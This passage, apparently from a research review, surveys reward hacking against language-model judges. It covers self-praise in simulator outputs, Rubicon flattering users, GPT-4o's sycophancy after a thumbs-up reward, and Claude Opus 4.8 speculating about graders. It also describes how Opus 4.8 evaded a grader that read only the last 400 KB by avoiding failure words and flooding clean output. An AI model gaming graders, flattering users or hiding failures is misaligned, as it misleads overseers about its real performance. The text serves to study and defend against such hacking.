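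Training was stable when the judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The reward was the average score multiplied by 5, for a maximum of 25. For part of the data, a rule checker also tested the prediction and gave 0 or 25. The team combined the two rewards at a ratio of 9 to 1.

The policy still learned to exploit the judge. It put praise for its own work inside the simulated responses, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both tactics raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

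The team describes three safeguards against self-praise by the policy. The rule checker supplied a reward that praise couldn't influence. The judge's instructions specified which content had to match exactly and which could vary, so praise in the content that had to match earned nothing. Software also extracted the prediction before grading, so the judge didn't see any self-praise in the policy's reasoning.

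The rule checker was probably a weak safeguard on its own. If the 9-to-1 ratio is the weighting within each reward, the checker can change the total by at most 2.5 points, while praise that raised all five of the judge's scores by one point would add 4.5. Praise that didn't change the checker's result would still increase the reward. Exact matching removes that incentive only for the content it covers.

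The team gives no figures for how common self-praise became or how much each safeguard reduced it. Its benchmark for simulators uses a language-model judge with the same five dimensions, so it might also miss self-praise. Agents trained inside the simulator improved on separate benchmarks, which is better evidence because it would be unlikely if the policy had mainly learned to praise itself.

Another failure came from how the team prepared its training data, not from the judge. The team cut each recorded session into several training examples that shared long openings, and training quickly collapsed. Using only one example per session solved the problem. A collapse under a language-model judge therefore does not by itself show that the policy has exploited a flaw in the judge.

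### Rules against praise

Researchers from Ant Group, Inclusion AI and Zhejiang University built a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics and used it to train a model called Rubicon (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*). The model learned to flatter users and praise its own answers. The researchers added rubrics that penalised this reward hacking and trained the model in several stages.

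An outside test of the released model gave mixed results. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares Rubicon-Preview with the Qwen3-30B-A3B model it started from. Rubicon-Preview did better on several open-ended benchmarks, especially Arena-Hard-v2.0, but worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test instruction following. A language model grades Arena-Hard, while programs check the other two. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned to score well with language-model judges. It could also mean that training improved the model's writing but made it worse at following exact instructions.

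The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot used the policy as its own critic for open-ended tasks. Kimi K2 compared pairs of its own answers, using general rubrics for qualities such as clarity and rubrics that people had written for particular instructions. Moonshot first trained it to judge answers using preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with the policy's latest answers to questions with checkable results.

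Moonshot argues that this also improves the critic's judgment on open-ended questions, but reports no experiment that isolates the effect. The CompassJudger-2 results give some reason to doubt this, since the small judge improved far less on users' requests than on questions with a correct answer.

Two of Kimi K2's rules are meant to prevent reward hacking. An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, or explain why it is a good answer. On instruction-following tasks, a separate "hack-check" looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. Moonshot doesn't report how often any of these problems occurred.

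The rules that remove one exploitable error may also create another by making the model overconfident. Moonshot warns that they penalise disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and that the general rubric favours direct, decisive answers. On the fever question, for example, an answer that confidently gives one dose might beat one that explains that the dose depends on the child's weight, which is unknown.

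Kimi K2 scored 85.0% in creative writing on Arena-Hard-v2.0, compared with 68.5% for Claude Opus 4. This is weak evidence that the critic worked, because the deceptive Llama policy trained by Liu and colleagues scored higher on a version of the same test. Human votes on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard are stronger evidence. In July 2025, more than 3,000 votes placed Kimi K2 first among open models and fifth overall. But the ranking reflects the whole model, and Moonshot doesn't compare Kimi K2 with a version trained without the critic.

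### When users supplied the reward

People can also reward flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

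The fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the case doesn't concern language-model critics alone. OpenAI says its rewards come from a variety of sources, but doesn't say whether any came from a language model.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a plain one on the primary reward and 0.3 higher on user ratings. If the primary reward has 80% of the weight, flattery lowers the total by 0.10. If the two are weighted equally, flattery raises the total by 0.05, so training would favor it even though neither reward has changed.

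This explanation is OpenAI's early assessment, not the result of a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, and that several may have contributed to the problem.

OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. This user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so it partly shared the new reward's bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

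By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. It also decided to give more weight to hands-on testing, which had produced the only warning.

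### Models that reason about their graders

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that, during training, the model increasingly speculated in its reasoning about how a grader would assess its work, before this had any clear effect on its behaviour. Anthropic calls this the most concerning trend in the training run because the model may be prioritising looking successful over succeeding.

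Anthropic examined a model's reasoning during training and found cases where it was thinking about the grader. In one early example, the task was to add a post to a business's scheduling tool. The model listed what "the grader probably checks", although the task didn't mention grading. In another, a user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model considered whether the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, and didn't ask the user about the problem. It isn't clear from these examples whether the grader was a program or a language model.

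Anthropic saw no clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model, and its tests found less misleading behaviour than in earlier models. For example, when asked to summarise flawed coding work, Claude Opus 4.8 left out important problems 3.7% of the time. But analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it also considered graders in a small share of training episodes without writing this down.

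None of the tests directly measured whether the model was gaming its training. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, flagged this when the company used it to compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

Automated monitoring of internal use also caught Claude Opus 4.8 trying to get past a language-model grader. The grader read the last 400 kilobytes of a coding session and sent Claude a message to continue if it found failing tests. Claude opened the script behind these messages and concluded that the grader was wrong to reject its work. It then avoided writing words such as "failed" and produced a large amount of clean output to push the earlier failures out of the 400 kilobytes the grader read.

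Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare. This grader decided when the model could stop working and didn't provide a training reward. But a training judge that reads only the end of a long session would have the same weakness, and training would reward the policy for exploiting it. A more accurate judge wouldn't help unless it also read the earlier part of the session.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 favours Claude models when it acts as a judge. Telling it that Claude, rather than another developer's model, had written a transcript made no measurable difference to its scores. Opus 4.7 had shown a small bias towards Claude. A single smaller model had written all the transcripts, so the test measured only the effect of the label, not whether a judge favours writing that resembles its own.

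### Why the causes and rates remain uncertain

Reward hacking in real training runs is hard to trace to a cause because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the judge's biases are hard to separate and nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Deliberately planting biases in the judge avoids these problems but can't show which biases matter in practice.

Developers' reports provide that missing evidence. The Qwen team and Huang, Zhuang and colleagues both encountered self-praise without planting a bias, and Moonshot wrote a rule against it, so self-praise probably isn't specific to one judge. The policy that collapsed into writing empty openers also did so without a planted bias.

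These reports can't show how common reward hacking is, because developers choose which failures to publish and can't report the ones they never noticed. Developers may also prefer to describe problems they have already fixed. Their accounts seldom include error rates. They also seldom compare two runs that differ only in the proposed remedy, so the remedy may get credit for an improvement that came from another change.

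Developers could learn more by regrading saved outputs under stricter rules. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes this check in a research run where the policy increasingly wrote that it had satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. By step 600, all eight answers in 41.2% of groups received full credit, so only other rewards, such as length penalties, could distinguish between them.

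The researchers searched for answers with phrases that claimed success and had Qwen3-32B grade them again, with new instructions not to reward such claims alone and to quote the text that supported each score. Some of the answers may have deserved full credit, so the 41.2% isn't an error rate. The search could also miss claims in unfamiliar wording, and the second grader was itself a language model. But the method needs only saved outputs and their rubrics, so a developer could use it to estimate how much of a past reward came from unsupported claims.
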